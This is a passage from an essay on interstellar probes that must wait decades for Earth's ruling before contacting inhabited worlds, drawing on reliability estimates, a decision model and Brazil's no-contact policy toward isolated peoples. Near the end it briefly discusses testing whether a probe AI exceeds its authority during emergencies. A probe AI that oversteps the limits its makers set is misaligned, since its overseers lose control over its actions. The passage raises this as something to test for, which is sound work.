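If the inhabitants find the probe and call it first, radio silence becomes harder to interpret. Centauri Dreams describes two policies that hidden alien probes might follow. They might only report the call, or they might reply if their makers had authorised it in advance. Only the first policy leaves the decision to the makers, but the probe's silence might still influence the inhabitants, who could take it for indifference or a threat.

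Michaud mostly asks questions, including whether the probe should follow *Star Trek*'s rule against interference and whether it should signal to planets at all. He also describes how Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov had earlier recommended prolonged study, followed by a decision either to make open contact or to leave without giving the inhabitants any evidence of the visit. A probe could refer that decision to Earth, provided its study had left no evidence.

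Watson's plan is the most detailed, but it is a blog post with no experiments or peer review, so its value depends on whether the reasoning holds up. Watson would have the probe start in the outer system and enter the inner system only once it could leave immediately and clean up after itself. The probe would then pull back in stages as the inhabitants became better able to detect it.

| Watson's threat level | What the inhabitants could detect | What the probe does |
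|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because nobody intelligent lives there | Works on the surface and in orbit |
| 1 | Only what they can detect without technology | Keeps surface work isolated from them |
| 2 | Work on the planet | Ends surface work |
| 3 | Work in orbit or nearby | Leaves orbit and hides its flybys inside asteroids |
| 4 | Work in the inner system | Moves everything but the hidden flybys to the outer system |

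Watson sensibly ties each retreat to what the inhabitants can detect, but the order of the retreats is doubtful. Watson keeps probes in low orbit at levels 1 and 2, when people could already see a large one with the naked eye. A small device on a remote mountain might be harder to notice.

The asteroids fail the test more clearly. Watson would put probes inside asteroids on elongated orbits that repeatedly bring them close to the planet. If the steering failed, one might eventually hit the planet. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 metres across, but it injured more than a thousand people. If the planet had an industrial society, Watson would also send empty asteroids past it to see how the inhabitants respond, which is hard to reconcile with his own rule that the probe should never look like an imminent threat.

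Watson also allows the probe to build extensively in the outer system, and to copy itself and launch the copies while it studies the planet. But he lets it postpone launches indefinitely, and a probe waiting for Earth's ruling would have to do so from the start.

In a second post, Watson has the probe signal from a neighbouring star to ask a known industrial society for permission before it sends a copy. If the inhabitants refuse or give contradictory answers, it doesn't send one. Waiting there is better than waiting anywhere inside the system, since nothing has arrived yet. But Watson treats silence after a deadline as consent, even though he lists several reasons for silence, including that the inhabitants couldn't interpret the message or couldn't agree on a reply.

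### Keeping the probe working

If a probe is 50 light-years from Earth and people there deliberate for ten years, it has to wait 110 years for an answer, after a voyage that may have taken centuries, and it needs power throughout. A radioisotope generator like Voyager's has no moving parts and needs no maintenance, but nobody can turn it off, as *Son of Daedalus, Flying Closer to Another Star* (2010), a paper on the Icarus design, points out. The heat from its plutonium-238 halves every 88 years, so only about 2 percent would be left after a 500-year voyage. A nuclear reactor could stay off until arrival, because uranium hardly decays in that time. Solar panels would also work, but the probe would have to move closer to the star, where the inhabitants are more likely to see it.

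Parts also wear out. Suppose each part lasts 50 years on average and the probe replaces it with a spare when it fails. Over 110 years, each part would fail 2.2 times on average. With six spares for each part, the probe has a 99 percent chance of having enough of any one part. But if it has 1,000 essential parts, the chance of having enough of all of them is less than one in a thousand. Ten spares for each part would raise that chance to 98 percent. If Earth then deliberated for 50 years instead of ten, it would drop to 75 percent, so a longer debate on Earth makes it less likely that a working probe will receive the ruling.

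Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that spares do not degrade. A dormant probe avoids wear, but radiation damages its parts whether or not they are running, as *The Andromeda Study* (2017) explains. Carrying eleven of everything would also make the probe many times heavier.

Hein and Baxter suggest that a probe carry raw material and a 3D printer and recycle its worn parts. But *Research Programs Arising from 'Oumuamua Considered as an Alien Craft* (2021), about an interstellar object that passed through our solar system in 2017, points out that recycling can't recover material that dust has worn away, and that the repair machinery has to last too.

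Larger machines need more upkeep. *World ships* (2020) describes a model in which a huge crewed vessel needs a replacement part every 20 seconds to reach 85 percent reliability, or more than 170 million parts over 110 years. A waiting probe should therefore be as small and simple as its work allows.

Radiation also changes the contents of memory. *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight* gives error rates for a one-megabit memory chip near Earth that range from ten a day for a commercial type to one every 2,800 years for a radiation-hardened type. At the lower rate, a gigabyte would still collect about 300 errors over a 110-year hold. The probe can correct most of them by comparing several stored copies. Earth can help by regularly sending a checksum, a short number calculated from the correct software, so that the probe can tell whether its own copy has changed. Errors that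 alter how the probe makes decisions are more serious than lost data.

Some satellites have worked again after decades of silence, which is encouraging. Wentworth describes an American military satellite launched in 1965 that fell silent in 1967 and was transmitting again in 2013. An amateur radio satellite came back in 2002 after 21 years of silence, when its short-circuited battery failed in a way that let the solar panels power it. But neither had to do anything difficult while silent, and both came back by luck. A probe that sleeps through most of its wait has to wake on schedule, and Earth should repeat its ruling for years in case it doesn't.

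### Can any action towards a superior AI be proved safe?

Hein and Baxter argue that if an Ambassador probe met a more capable alien AI, it could never prove that the alien would react safely to anything the probe did. That would include staying silent and leaving, so the argument seems to undermine any holding action the probe could take while it waits for Earth.

One argument relies on Löb's theorem, by which the probe can prove "if there is a proof that the alien program is safe, then the program is safe" only if it can already prove that the program is safe. The argument generously assumes that the probe has the alien's complete code, but concludes that the probe still can't prove either statement because it is weaker at deduction than the alien.

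The theorem only links the two statements, and gives no reason to think that the probe can't prove the program safe. To conclude that it can't, Hein and Baxter need a separate, false assumption that a program can verify only programs no more powerful than itself. For example, if a chess program plays better than any human but discards illegal moves in its last step, a much simpler program could prove that it never makes an illegal move by checking only that step.

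Rice's theorem would support them better. It shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a particular kind of behaviour. But the theorem applies to weak programs as well as powerful ones, and it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program.

Löb's theorem matters when one reasoner wants to trust another's proofs without checking them. If a probe could prove, for every statement, that a proof of it would make it true, it could also prove every statement, including false ones. That is why the theorem comes up in the research Hein and Baxter cite on AIs that design their own successors. But a probe could check an alien's proof line by line instead of trusting it, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The probe still couldn't know whether the alien was running the code it had sent, or whether "safe" in the proof meant what people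 on Earth would want it to mean.

Hein and Baxter are probably right that the probe couldn't be sure, but simply because it would know too little about the alien. They accept that a meeting might still end harmlessly and suggest that empathy could help.

If no action can be proven safe, the lack of proof doesn't favor any of them, but the probe can still compare how much each would reveal. Sitting quietly in the outer system reveals, at most, that the probe exists. Sending a greeting and a star map also reveals where it came from, and a hostile alien could use that information whatever reasoning led the probe to send it.

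Hiding is also risky. Watson accepts that no concealment would work against a sufficiently advanced civilization, and a civilization that found a probe disguised as an asteroid might take it for a spy. If the probe meets a superior AI, keeping silent in a plain orbit seems better than camouflage.

### A century's hold at 50 light-years

Suppose a probe has braked in the outer system of a star 50 light-years away. It sends a small scout past one of the planets. The scout photographs fields, roads and walled towns, but finds no factories and detects no radio signals. The probe asks Earth whether it may make contact. Its answer time is 100 + D years.

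| Event | Year if D = 10 | Year if D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Earth receives it and acknowledges it at once | 50 | 50 |
| Earth sends its ruling | 60 | 100 |
| The acknowledgement reaches the probe | 100 | 100 |
| The ruling reaches the probe | 110 | 150 |

The makers need to have told the probe what to do if no acknowledgement has arrived soon after year 100.

Watson's plan would put small probes in low orbit around this planet and withdraw them as the inhabitants' technology improved. Watson assumes a flight of about 50 years, so he reasons that a society that looked pre-industrial at launch would hardly have reached space by the time the probe arrived. The hold alone is more than twice as long. A 110-year hold that began on Earth in 1750 would have ended in 1860, after astronomers had found Uranus and Neptune with telescopes. If deliberation had taken 50 years,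 the hold would have ended in 1900, when people were already sending radio messages. The probe couldn't tell from photographs of walled towns whether the next century would bring that much change or very little.

The probe should therefore withdraw at the start instead of in stages. Its exhaust becomes easier to see as the inhabitants' telescopes improve, so the safest time to move is while they have none. The scout should use a weak engine and settle in an orbit around the star that never crosses the planet's, so that it can't hit the planet if it fails. From there it can keep observing the planet without transmitting towards it. The main probe can stay in the outer system and mine at most one small asteroid for spare parts, but it should stop copying itself and postpone any launches. It should also warn the nearest sister probes and keep the original photographs.

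This plan does fairly well on the test. The probe can reverse all of it except the marks on the asteroid. The inhabitants know nothing about the visitor, and Earth can still choose either to make contact or to leave them alone. If both craft fail, they stay in orbit. The plan is weakest on endurance. With ten spares of each part, the calculated chance of failure is 2 percent if D = 10 and 25 percent if D = 50, so a second probe is well worth sending. The plan also doesn't help if something happens on the planet that makes waiting harmful.

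Even if the probe reports every year, Earth's ruling will rest on news that is a century old by the time the ruling reaches the probe. Before acting on a permission, the probe would have to send the scout past the planet again to check that Earth's picture of the inhabitants was still accurate. That second flight would be riskier than the first, because by then the inhabitants might have telescopes that could spot the scout.

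## When waiting removes the choice

A probe that takes no action while it waits for Earth to decide can still lose the choice. A disaster may strike the inhabited planet, the inhabitants may notice the probe or call it, its spare parts may run out, or another probe may arrive and act first. The risk depends on how long the answer takes. If Earth deliberates for ten years, a probe at Proxima waits about 18 years for an answer, and a probe 95 light-years away waits 200.

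### How a choice can end early

Suppose a probe sees that an asteroid will hit an inhabited planet and asks Earth whether it may push the asteroid aside. Astronomers can usually project the path of a known asteroid about a century ahead. If the probe found the asteroid that early and needed the last ten years for the push, Earth's answer would arrive in time only if the probe were within about 45 light-years. Waiting also makes the job harder, because a push one year before impact can need to be roughly ten times as strong as a push ten years before. Comets give less notice. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring less than two years before it passed close to Mars in October 2014, and no star other than the Sun is near enough for a probe there to get an answer from Earth in two years.

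Epidemics and wars can be quicker still. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, about half the time a probe at Proxima would need to send Earth a question and get an answer. A ballistic missile crosses an ocean in half an hour. A probe probably couldn't do much about an alien epidemic or war, since it would know almost nothing about alien medicine or politics. In those cases, waiting for Earth may not remove any real choice.

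A probe can no longer choose to stay hidden once the inhabitants are able to see it. On Earth, people built the first walled towns roughly 10,000 years ago and the first telescope in 1608. A visitor that arrived at a random moment in between would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing telescopes appear during a 200-year wait, while one that arrived in 1500 would have been certain to see them. Even after the probe could be detected, Earth could still decide whether it should speak.

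Waiting for Earth's decision is harder when the inhabitants call the probe directly. They would expect a reply within minutes or days, and if none came, they would draw their own conclusions from the silence. Earth could still authorize a reply 200 years later, but it would reach the callers' distant descendants.

The probe becomes much more likely to fail during a long wait. With ten spares for each of 1,000 essential parts, the estimated chance of failure rises from 2 percent over 110 years to 94 percent over 200. Fourteen spares of each part would bring the 200-year estimate back to 2 percent.

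A sail that can't stop has only a few hours at its target, so it will have passed by the time Earth's answer to a referral arrives. Other opportunities recur, such as the chance to leave Earth for Mars on an economical path, which comes about every 26 months. A mission that misses one departure can take the next.

| What ends the choice | Assumed rate or time | Chance that it has ended after 18 years | After 200 years |
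|---|---|---|---|
| A one-kilometre asteroid hits the planet | Once in 500,000 years | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| A society with walled towns invents the telescope | Once in 9,600 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| Nuclear war, in a society with the weapons | 0.5% a year | 9% | 63% |
| The probe runs out of spares | Ten spares for each part | Almost 0 | 94% |
| The inhabitants call and expect a reply | Minutes to days | Certain | Certain |
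| The probe flies past | Hours | Certain | Certain |

The asteroid figure is the usual estimate for Earth. The telescope figure comes from one planet's history, and the war figure is a guess, since people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years.

### Later probes with other orders

A probe launched later may arrive earlier, because spacecraft get faster. Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, imagines a civilization that keeps launching faster probes at the same star and works out which one gets there first. In his simpler case, speed rises steadily with time. Let F be the number of years the first probe needs for the trip, and s the number of years it takes engineers to add that probe's speed again. A probe launched in year x then arrives in year

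x + F × s / (x + s)

A probe launched very early travels slowly, and a very late launch adds more waiting than the faster trip saves. The probe launched in year √(F × s) − s arrives first.

Smith takes Voyager 2 as the first probe and sets s, the time scale on which probe speeds grow, at 100 years. Voyager 2 would take 80,000 years to reach one of the nearest stars. If speeds grew linearly, a probe launched about 2,730 years later would get there first, 5,560 years after Voyager 2's launch. For a star about 100 light-years away, the first probe to arrive would leave in year 14,000 and get there in year 28,200, nearly two million years before Voyager 2. If speeds grew exponentially instead, with s at 200 years, the first probe to reach the nearby star would leave after only 1,200 years and take 200 years to get there. Smith calls his approach very rudimentary and warns that the space age so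 far gives little basis for choosing s.

By the same formula, probes launched near the best date arrive at almost the same time, which matters more for referral than which probe wins. In Smith's example at 100 light-years, a probe that leaves a century after the winner reaches the target less than a year behind it. Probes launched over a span of nearly 3,400 years would all arrive within 200 years of the winner, while the winner might still be waiting for Earth's ruling.

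Smith does not discuss what orders these probes would carry. Such slow probes could receive new instructions for almost the whole voyage, so a single owner could keep their orders consistent. This is harder when the probes have different owners or when a fast probe is already on its way.

Suppose a probe travels at a tenth of light speed to a star 50 light-years away and arrives in year 500. It asks Earth whether it may make contact, and the ruling reaches it in year 610. A second probe, which left Earth in year 300 at a fifth of light speed, arrives in year 550. Earth first hears of the discovery that same year, too late to warn the second probe. The first probe can warn it sooner, because a signal sent in year 500 meets it in year 508, which leaves it 42 years to prepare to wait too. This works only if the second probe's owners told it to respect somebody else's referral. A rival company's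 probe might contact the inhabitants on arrival, and Earth's ruling would then come too late to decide whether contact happens.

An older debate concerns whether to launch early at all. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy calculated when it is better to postpone a launch because a later craft would overtake it. Centauri Dreams' *The Order of Interstellar Arrival* (2023) connects this to A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus", in which a crew wakes at Alpha Centauri to find that people who left later have already settled there. Launching late would reduce overtaking only if everyone able to launch held back.

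### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a choice has the same chance, k, of lapsing in each year. The probability that it survives a wait of T years is

exp(−kT)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Over 200 years, a choice that lapses at 0.01 percent a year survives with probability 98 percent. At 0.1 percent a year the figure is 82 percent, and at 1 percent a year it is 13.5 percent. If several independent dangers threaten the same choice, their rates add up.

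Suppose the probe can either act at once, with a 0.6 chance of choosing rightly, or wait T years for a ruling that has a 0.9 chance of being right. If the choice lapses at a constant rate k per year, it survives the wait with probability exp(−kT). Count a right choice as 1 and a wrong or lapsed one as 0. Acting now is worth 0.6, and waiting is worth 0.9 × exp(−kT). Waiting is better if the choice has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving, so kT must be below 0.405. For a wait of 200 years, k must be below about 0.2 percent a year, or one lapse in 500 years on average.

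However, a wrong act could do serious harm. If it does as much harm as a right act does good, it counts as −1. Acting now is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and waiting is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × exp(−kT). Waiting is better if kT is below 1.386, so the threshold for 200 years rises to about 0.69 percent a year. If a wrong act does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right act does good, acting now is worse than doing nothing, and waiting is better no matter how quickly the choice lapses.

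The longer the wait, the lower the annual risk of losing the choice must be for waiting to be better. At Proxima, with an 18-year wait, waiting is better up to a risk of 2.2 percent a year if a wrong act does no harm, and up to 7.5 percent if it does. At 1,000 light-years, the limits are 0.02 and 0.07 percent.

### Where the model fails

The chances of 0.6 and 0.9 are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If Earth's ruling had a 0.7 chance of being right, the threshold would fall from 0.2 percent to 0.08 percent.

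Earth's ruling also becomes less reliable as the wait grows, because it rests on older news. Suppose Earth's advantage over the probe starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 0.2 percent a year. After 200 years, the ruling would have about a 0.8 chance of being right, and the threshold would drop to about 0.14 percent. The advantage would shrink much faster for a question about a government than for one about microbes.

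The rate k is seldom constant. The probe's spares last for a century and then run out quickly. An asteroid on a known path will not hit this year but will hit on a known date. For dangers like these, the probe should compare the date directly with the answer time, because an average rate would be misleading.

The model also assigns no value to a lapsed choice, which is often too pessimistic. If the right decision was to leave the inhabitants alone, the probe has been carrying it out since it arrived, so a disaster that ends the wait deprives them of nothing the probe should have given them. Waiting does the most harm when the right decision was to step in. It then does harm even if the choice remains open, because people whom contact might have helped die in the meantime.

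The largest omission is that a waiting probe can change its mind. Suppose it gets warning of half the lapses and can then act on its own judgement, with a 0.6 chance of being right. Write S for exp(−kT), the probability that the choice survives. If a wrong act counts as 0, waiting is worth 0.9S + 0.3(1 − S), and the 0.2 percent threshold rises to 0.35 percent. With warning every time, waiting would be better at any lapse rate. This requires a probe that is allowed to act without a ruling and can still act well in an emergency. The second condition is doubtful, because a hurried intervention would probably go worse than a prepared one.

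### Isolated peoples

For almost forty years, Brazil has followed a policy of this kind, waiting but allowing emergency action, toward isolated peoples, who know that outsiders exist but avoid contact with them. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, counts 196 such groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), a Reuters report.

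For decades Brazil sent missions to contact isolated Indigenous peoples, and disease followed. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Nambikwara lost 90 percent of their population between 1948 and 1956, and that the Xokleng of Santa Catarina lost at least 73 percent in the two years from 1941. The government adopted a no-contact policy in 1987 because of the harm earlier contacts had done, according to Mongabay's *Methods to recognize the Amazon's isolated peoples* (2025). Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, now tries to protect these peoples' land and leave them alone.

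Funai has also kept a small unit that makes contact as a last resort, when a people is at imminent risk of a disastrous encounter with outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples* describes how a Funai team met a group of Korubo in October 1996 after months of watching and waiting. Even planned contact can leave people vulnerable for years. Funai contacted another Korubo group in 2019. CTI (2025), a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, reported that two Korubo children, one of them from that group, had died of preventable causes within a three-month period.

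Sometimes the isolated people end the wait themselves. In November 2026 about 20 Awá approached a Funai post and a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in the state of Maranhão. The villagers gave them food, and they returned to the forest, according to Correio Braziliense's *Grupo de indígenas isolados entram em contato com aldeia no Maranhão* (2026). A regional Indigenous organisation noticed how thin the children and old people were. Survival International, quoted in ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026), says the Awá asked a government team for yams. The group suspects that pressure from loggers and other intruders drove them out, but nobody yet knows why they came.

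This is close to the case of a probe that receives a direct call. The people present had to decide whether to hand over food, and refusing would also have been an answer. Officials had planned part of their response in advance. A standing health ordinance required them to set up a body to advise managers and local teams, and Funai activated its contingency plan. Local leaders went further and closed the territory to outsiders, including the authorities, to keep disease out. But the encounter didn't end the wait altogether. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said that a brief encounter does not necessarily mean that a group has given up its isolation, and the policy is still not to seek contact.

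### How many people contact has killed

Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, found accounts of 117 epidemics after contact in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the epidemics. On average an epidemic killed 25 percent of the population in a year, and the worst killed 97 percent.

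Epidemics became less deadly over time. The study's statistical model gives a first-year death rate of 24 percent for a contact made in 1963 and 10 percent for one made in 2015. Every recorded epidemic since 2000 killed fewer than 5 percent, but there were only four, and two were outbreaks of hepatitis, which kills relatively few of the people it infects. These figures cover only recorded epidemics, so they leave out contacts that caused no epidemic and some that killed many people but were poorly recorded.

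Kim Hill was present within weeks of several first contacts. From that experience, he and his two co-authors conclude that a team can keep deaths near zero if it brings food and round-the-clock medical care, and stays. Missionaries cared for the Yora of Peru for up to six months and then took leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. When a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay made contact in 1978, the outsiders treated pneumonia with antibiotics and fed the sick, and one person died.

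A probe would be unlikely to infect anyone, because alien biology would probably differ too much from ours. But if the inhabitants came to depend on it for medicine, food or advice, they could suffer badly when it broke down, just as the Yora suffered when the missionaries left. A probe that expects to run out of spares within a century therefore has a reason not to start providing such help.

### The argument for controlled contact

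In a 2015 editorial in *Science*, Hill and Robert Walker argued that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples instead of leaving them alone. They thought loggers, miners and drug smugglers would reach all these groups sooner or later, and a careful meeting would be safer than an accidental one. They wanted medical staff and translators ready to stay for at least a year, according to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*.

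Walker, Kesler and Hill tested part of this argument the following year in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016), using satellite images to follow the gardens and clearings of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. One large group, with about 400 people, was growing. The other seven had an estimated population of fewer than 120 each and showed no sizable growth. The paper recommends contact if a population is not growing and the government can organise the contact well. If the government can't, the paper recommends better protection and a better plan. It recommends only watching groups that are growing.

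During the study, one of the eight groups made contact in June 2014, and another abandoned its village later that year, with nobody knowing where its people had gone. Those two events in 97 group-years of observation mean that about 2 percent of groups a year stopped living in isolation where they were. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 7 percent. According to Popular Science's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe reaches out for help in the Brazilian Amazon*, advocates estimate that half of the world's isolated groups could disappear within a decade without proper safeguards, which is about 7 percent a year, the top of that range.

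If a choice lapses at a rate of 2 percent a year, then in the model, waiting is the better choice for at most 20 years if a wrong act does no harm, and for at most 69 years if it does as much harm as a right act does good. At 7 percent, those limits fall to about 6 and 20 years. On these figures, Walker and Hill have a serious argument.

The figures are open to objection, however, because a group whose gardens stay the same size is not necessarily dying out. It may have turned to hunting and gathering, which satellites can't see. The researchers admit this but think it unlikely to change their result much. They also write that isolated people want trade and stay isolated mostly out of fear. This claim comes from interviews with people who had already made contact, so it leaves out those who died or who still refuse contact.

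Survival International called the editorial dangerous and misleading because the contacts it gave as examples had left many people dead. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) argued that companies and governments that wanted the land would take over any programme of controlled contact. Peru had already opened about a third of the reserve meant for the Yora to gas exploitation, despite a policy of leaving people alone. This doesn't refute the mortality figures, but it makes a well-run contact less likely than the best cases suggest.

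Feather also objects that the choice belongs to the isolated people, and says outsiders should protect the land, improve public health around it and have doctors ready in case the people come out. In Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, a group of Peruvian Indigenous federations calls the proposal "arrogant and irresponsible". The anthropologist John Bodley, in a letter published beside Feather's, added that nobody knows whether contact would be a good choice, since it could mean joining the world's poor.

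Both sides agree that the groups will probably not survive without much better protection from intruders. Better protection lowers k, so nobody has to choose between acting badly now and waiting too long. Ethnoground's *The Decade of Contact* (2017) rejects the choice between forced contact and leaving people alone, and calls for protocols for cases where contact is about to happen anyway.

The case of one man in Rondônia, the last of his people, shows how hard it is to judge such a wait. The Brazilian government tried to contact him, and he refused. According to National Geographic, officials then patrolled his forest and left him seeds and tools. He died in 2022, still alone. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the aim was to save his people or to respect his choice.

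These cases are a limited guide for the makers of a probe, for two reasons. The isolated peoples know about outsiders and have mostly refused contact, whereas the inhabitants of a distant planet would not know there was anything to refuse. Also, the main danger in the Amazon comes from other outsiders, a danger that a distant planet would face only if other probes arrived with worse orders.

### Whether a missed rescue is a harm

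The model counted a lapsed choice as zero, as if nothing bad had happened. But if a probe could have turned an asteroid aside and a million inhabitants died while it waited for permission, many people would say the waiting had done harm.

Others distinguish between doing harm and failing to prevent it. They think a probe that causes a war has done something much worse than a probe that watches one, and that strangers have no general duty to rescue. The dispute over isolated peoples is similar. Walker and Hill think it is unethical to leave people exposed to accidental contact, and they weigh deaths from neglect against deaths from contact. Their critics give more weight to the harm outsiders would do by forcing a meeting. They also point out that governments license some of the intruders, so the state's first duty is to stop doing harm itself. Earth would bear no such blame for an asteroid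 or a plague around another star.

The model can include either view. In the table, a right choice counts as 1, and the last column gives the highest yearly rate of lapse at which waiting 200 years is still better than acting now.

| A wrong act counts as | A lapsed choice counts as | Waiting wins if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.69% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.20% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.09% |

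If a missed rescue counts as a harm equal to a wrong act, the threshold falls from 0.69 back to 0.20 percent. This matches the top row because the comparison depends only on the difference in harm between a wrong act and a lapsed choice, which is zero in both rows.

Disagreement over how to count a missed rescue can reverse the decision. Suppose a society has a 0.5 percent yearly risk of destroying itself, and a wrong act counts as −1. Someone who counts a missed rescue as zero would have the probe wait 200 years, although the society has only a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. Someone who counts it as −1 would have the probe act now. Better measurements would not settle which value is right, so the makers would need to choose one before launch or leave it to whoever has to make the decision.

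### Why most living worlds can wait

Most of the dangers described so far threaten civilizations. A planet without one changes far more slowly. Earth has had five great mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or one every 108 million years. At that rate, a biosphere has only about a 0.2 percent chance of suffering one in 200,000 years, the time a signal would take to cross the whole galaxy and return. Individual species die out more often. If a species lasts a million years on average, it has a 0.02 percent chance of disappearing during a 200-year wait.

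These rates are hundreds or thousands of times lower than even the strictest thresholds for a wait of 200 years. A probe that requests permission to land among microbes therefore loses almost nothing by waiting except some of its working life. If it breaks down, Earth can still make the choice later by sending a replacement, because the microbes will almost certainly still be there after another thousand years.

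Such worlds are also the ones a probe is most likely to find. Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, and people have had telescopes for a little over 400 of those years. A visitor arriving at a random time would have had about one chance in eight million of finding anyone with a telescope. Other planets may have had quite different histories, though. People would also probably send probes first to stars with suspicious radio signals instead of choosing targets at random, and a society that sends radio signals is one of the least able to wait.

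## Who decides when no answer can come in time

When a decision can't wait for Earth's answer, someone or something else has to make it. A probe's makers can write rules in advance, let the probe judge within limits, or send a decision-maker with it. They can also transmit a newer AI, set up a centre of authority closer to the probe, or keep every probe close enough to Earth to get an answer in time.

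### Standing instructions

The probe's makers list the situations it might meet and assign an action to each. The Prime Directive is the shortest such list, with a single rule that covers every inhabited planet. Under Watson's much longer plan, the probe must do nothing that endangers humanity, harms any actual or potential intelligence, or endangers itself. The plan also uses telescope observations before launch to place the target system in one of six cases, from no sign of life to activity throughout the system.

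Good rules restrict where the probe goes, because a probe that stays off living worlds has far fewer hurried decisions to make. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that ethical civilizations might have their probes watch living worlds without landing, take materials only from airless bodies, and seed a planet with life only if it is sterile. Cook's instructions, by contrast, allowed him to land and left the rest to his judgement.

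*Advancing Interstellar Science* (2025) proposes rules for how Earth might handle visitors from other stars. An international committee would watch an object closely, without signalling to it, until it had passed its nearest point to the Sun, where natural objects usually release more gas and so are easier to identify. If the object still looked artificial, the UN Security Council, scientific advisers, and cultural and religious representatives would deliberate for 72 hours before anyone wrote a message. The 2026 declaration sets no deadline for this kind of decision.

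*Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (Gruber, 2025) proposes a score for judging when an attempt to communicate is worth more than silence. Gruber starts from the paradox that communication becomes more urgent but less likely to succeed as people learn more about how dangerous an object is. A probe could carry a formula like this, and people could argue about its weights before launch. The probe would still need to estimate how dangerous the other side was, which is the hardest thing for it to judge.

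The strongest argument for standing instructions is that everyone can read them. A 2015 statement by SETI experts called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message, but *SETI and Democracy* (2020) points out that neither this statement nor the 1989 declaration explains what would count as enough consultation. A planned launch would give people a reason to settle that question and decades to do it.

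A rule may not cover what a probe finds. Michaud asks what would happen if a probe found something so unlike known life that nobody could say whether it was alive. A rule about living worlds wouldn't help in that case. Rules can also forbid more than their authors intended. Watson tells the probe to stay hidden until it has ruled out "any possibility" of a resulting threat to humanity. Observation could never rule out every possibility, so a probe that followed this literally would never make contact, even though contact is the goal of Watson's mission.

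*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) describes a similar flaw in proposals to stop sending messages into space until people know more about the risks. Only a discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence could provide that knowledge, so the ban would last until then. A probe orbiting an inhabited planet could collect much more information than a radio telescope, but it couldn't determine how the inhabitants would react to contact without making contact.

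### Delegated judgement

The makers can let the probe make some decisions itself, within limits they set. If the inhabitants launch their first satellites into its path, for example, it can move even though no rule covers that case. Physical limits are the firmest, since a probe without a lander can't land, however good its reasons for landing seem.

Today's spacecraft have little discretion. Stahl (2025) writes in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission relied on human control. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports a study by the engineer Alex Ellery, who concluded that current AI couldn't run a ship whose passengers live and die on the way to another star. He thinks that job would require new hybrid forms of AI.

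Hein and Baxter expected specialised AI to handle most of a probe's work. Contact would need much more, including social intelligence and a grasp of ambiguous language. When they wrote in 2018, the median forecast put human-level general AI around the middle of this century, about when they expected the first interstellar launch. AI has advanced quickly since then, and getting it to respect its limits now looks harder than getting it to converse.

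Hein and Baxter want extensive tests before launch, in simulations and in the Solar System. An AI could practise conversation with living organisms and with artificial agents that other programs had designed to defeat it. Testers could also leave a probe alone beyond Neptune for twenty years, stage a few emergencies, and see whether it exceeded its authority. This trial could reveal a careless or disobedient probe, but not how the probe would treat an alien, because there are no known aliens to test it with.

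### Carrying the decision-maker

A crew could decide on the spot, but Hein (2016) estimates in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* that transporting people takes around 100 tonnes each. Twelve people would therefore add about 1,200 tonnes to a mission whose computer probe already weighs 260 tonnes.

People might accept a human decision more readily than a machine's. But a voyage of 100 light-years at a tenth of light speed takes a thousand years. The crew who arrived would be remote descendants of the people Earth had chosen. They would also need resources and somewhere to live, so they would have a strong motive to decide that the planet is free to use.

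Hein also considers emulating human brains on a computer. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and some philosophers deny that a mind is a program. If it worked, the emulated people could stay switched off during the voyage and arrive with the outlook they had at launch.

Each mind running at full speed would need its own 260-tonne probe, so twelve would need over 3,000 tonnes of probes, outweighing twelve living passengers. But the twelve could take turns on a single computer, each thinking at a twelfth of normal speed. That would be fast enough for a decision that can wait a year, but hardly for one that has to be made in a day. If computing power per kilogram kept growing at the rate Hein and Baxter assumed, the payload would shrink to about a kilogram by 2090.

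Hein's list of designs also includes a "hive mind" of independent agents that cooperate or compete. The makers could send a council of people with opposing views instead of a single captain. The council would still be a few people out of billions, and its members wouldn't know how public opinion on Earth had changed since launch unless Earth kept them informed.

### Whether a predicted answer counts

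The probe could carry a system that only predicts what people on Earth would say. Its makers would train it on records of past debates, votes and rulings, and Earth would keep sending it news.

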